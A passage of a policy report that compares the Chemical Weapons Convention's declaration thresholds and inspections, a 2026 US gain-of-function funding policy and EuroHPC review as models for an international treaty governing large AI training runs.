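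### How the Convention adds up small amounts

The Convention applies the 1-tonne limit in Schedule 1 to a country's total, but applies the declaration threshold in Schedule 2 to each plant. Suppose a site has two plants that each make 900 kg of a Schedule 2 precursor a year. The site makes 1.8 tonnes in total, but it does not have to declare this production because neither plant makes more than 1 tonne.

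National totals provide a partial check. Governments must also report how much of each Schedule 2 chemical the whole country produced, imported and exported, with trade figures for each partner country. The treaty's wording implies that the national total should include the 1.8 tonnes. The OPCW can also compare what one country says it exported with what another says it imported. Under an AI treaty, inspectors could compare a country's reported training with the number of chips it has bought.

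Under Schedule 2, a site must declare if one of its plants exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or is expected to in the next one, so a company cannot leave the system by cutting production for a single year.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW may routinely inspect a site that makes more than 200 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals a year, counting only chemicals made in amounts above 30 tonnes. A site that makes 150 tonnes of phosgene and 60 tonnes of hydrogen cyanide reaches 210 tonnes, so it can be inspected. A site that makes 185 tonnes of phosgene and 25 tonnes of hydrogen cyanide has the same total output, but only the phosgene counts, so it is not subject to routine inspections.

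### Inspectors from outside

At Schedule 2 sites, OPCW inspectors compare production with the declarations and look for undeclared chemicals, especially those in Schedule 1. They take samples and have access to records. The OPCW must choose these sites so that no one can predict exactly when an inspection will happen. It selects Schedule 3 sites at random, giving some weight to geography and to what it knows about each site.

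A country can receive no more than three random inspections a year plus 5% of the number of sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. This limit also covers inspections of certain other chemical plants. A country with 100 sites can receive up to eight inspections. One with 1,000 sites can receive only 20, so its sites face on average at most a 2% chance of inspection in any year.

Members also have their own authorities. The British one reports to Parliament every year on declarations, inspections and licensing, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council generally needs a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes, for major decisions. No country has a veto there, whereas the United States and China would each have one under MIRI's draft.

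The best evidence that the Convention works comes from the weapons countries declared. By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 3,518 chemical weapons inspections, and members had destroyed 74 former weapons factories and converted 23 to peaceful use. The OPCW also tracks whether governments file their annual declarations, as in its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

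The Convention does less well against a government that is prepared to cheat. In October 2025, the head of the OPCW expressed great concern about a growing number of allegations of chemical weapons use around the world. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), its staff cannot start an investigation, and only member states can take decisive action. Under the same rule, inspectors for an AI treaty would have to wait for a government's formal request, even if they had good reason to suspect a secret training run.

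### The American policy of July 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment. The policy sets no minimum quantity, so it applies even to a single experiment.

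A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, can receive federal money only after an independent panel has reviewed it to make sure it is not the prohibited kind. The panel should finish within 90 days where practicable, or 30 in urgent cases, and the funding agency then decides.

Scientists classify their own proposals and attest to the result in writing, and their institutions certify it. The panel may audit up to 25% of the proposals that scientists said did not need review. If a project that has already begun turns out to be prohibited, the scientists must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

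The ban applies to federal funding, so a laboratory without it can still do the research. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such work would require new legislation. The government also exempts purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns.

Earlier American policies relied on lists, while the new policy uses a general description of risk. A description can cover an experiment that nobody thought to list, but scientists may disagree about what it includes. Even some who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make the rules less clear, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

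It is too early to know how well the policy works, because agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance. An earlier order keeps federally funded "potential" research suspended until the guidance and the review process are in place.

### What AI regulators could borrow

If the Lisbon startup proposed two models of the same size, one for insurance and one that finds security flaws, EuroHPC would review them in the same mode. A treaty with hazard classes could let the startup train the first after giving notice and require approval for the second. It could also combine hazard with size, much as the Convention sets a declaration threshold for phosgene that is 30,000 times the one for BZ. An AI treaty might have a high FLOP threshold for models that only transcribe speech and a much lower one for models trained on data about dangerous viruses.

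General-purpose models would be harder to classify because they can be dangerous but are also in everyday commercial use, which makes them more like phosgene than sarin. The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates phosgene through declarations and occasional inspections. MIRI's draft would treat large general-purpose models more like sarin, which makes sense only if the danger is as great as MIRI believes.

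The Convention bans chemical weapons no matter how innovative they are, and none of EuroHPC's criteria work this way. Merit can matter more in the other two systems. The EU directive has no banned class, so even class 4 work can get consent. The American policy bans a category of work, but a footnote to the definition requires weighing possible medical benefits against the harm. A scientist could therefore argue that a valuable experiment falls outside the banned category.

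A treaty could ban training of any size for certain purposes, such as helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would have trouble proving what a developer intended, but they could borrow the Convention's test of whether the amounts fit the stated purpose. The startup whose GPU hours could have supplied four times the computation its reported model needed would then have to explain the difference.

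EuroHPC also has no routine outside inspections. A treaty would need outside inspectors for the runs that developers report, and could add American-style audits of developers who say they are below the threshold. If the authority audited a random 25% of those statements and always recognised a false one, a developer who made four false statements would have about a 32% chance (0.75^4) of going undetected.

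### Judging a model before it exists

A laboratory can usually classify an experiment in advance because it knows a lot about the ingredients. Chemists know even more about theirs, since every batch of pure sarin is equally toxic. A developer who trains a large model from scratch has no comparable way to predict what the model will be able to do.

The EU directive requires laboratories to take the stricter precautions when in doubt. The hazard class of a large new model would nearly always be in doubt, so a treaty with the same rule would put most of these models in the highest class. Hazard classes would then work much like a size limit, because size would be the main reason for the doubt.

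The classes would be more useful for post-training. A developer who adapts an existing model starts with something like the laboratory's original microbe, which experts can test before the work begins. The new training data are a bit like the inserted genetic material. A model is unlikely to learn to break into computers from insurance claims, but it might from a large collection of security flaws. A reviewer could probably judge the startup's fine-tuning project reasonably well, but would be much less sure about the model the startup wants to train from scratch.

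For models trained from scratch, a treaty could combine checkpoint tests with the American rule on unexpected results. If a test found a prohibited ability, developers would stop training and would report the finding within 24 hours. The tests would have to be frequent enough to catch the problem early. If the startup tested its model only at the end of the 100-day run, training would already be finished.
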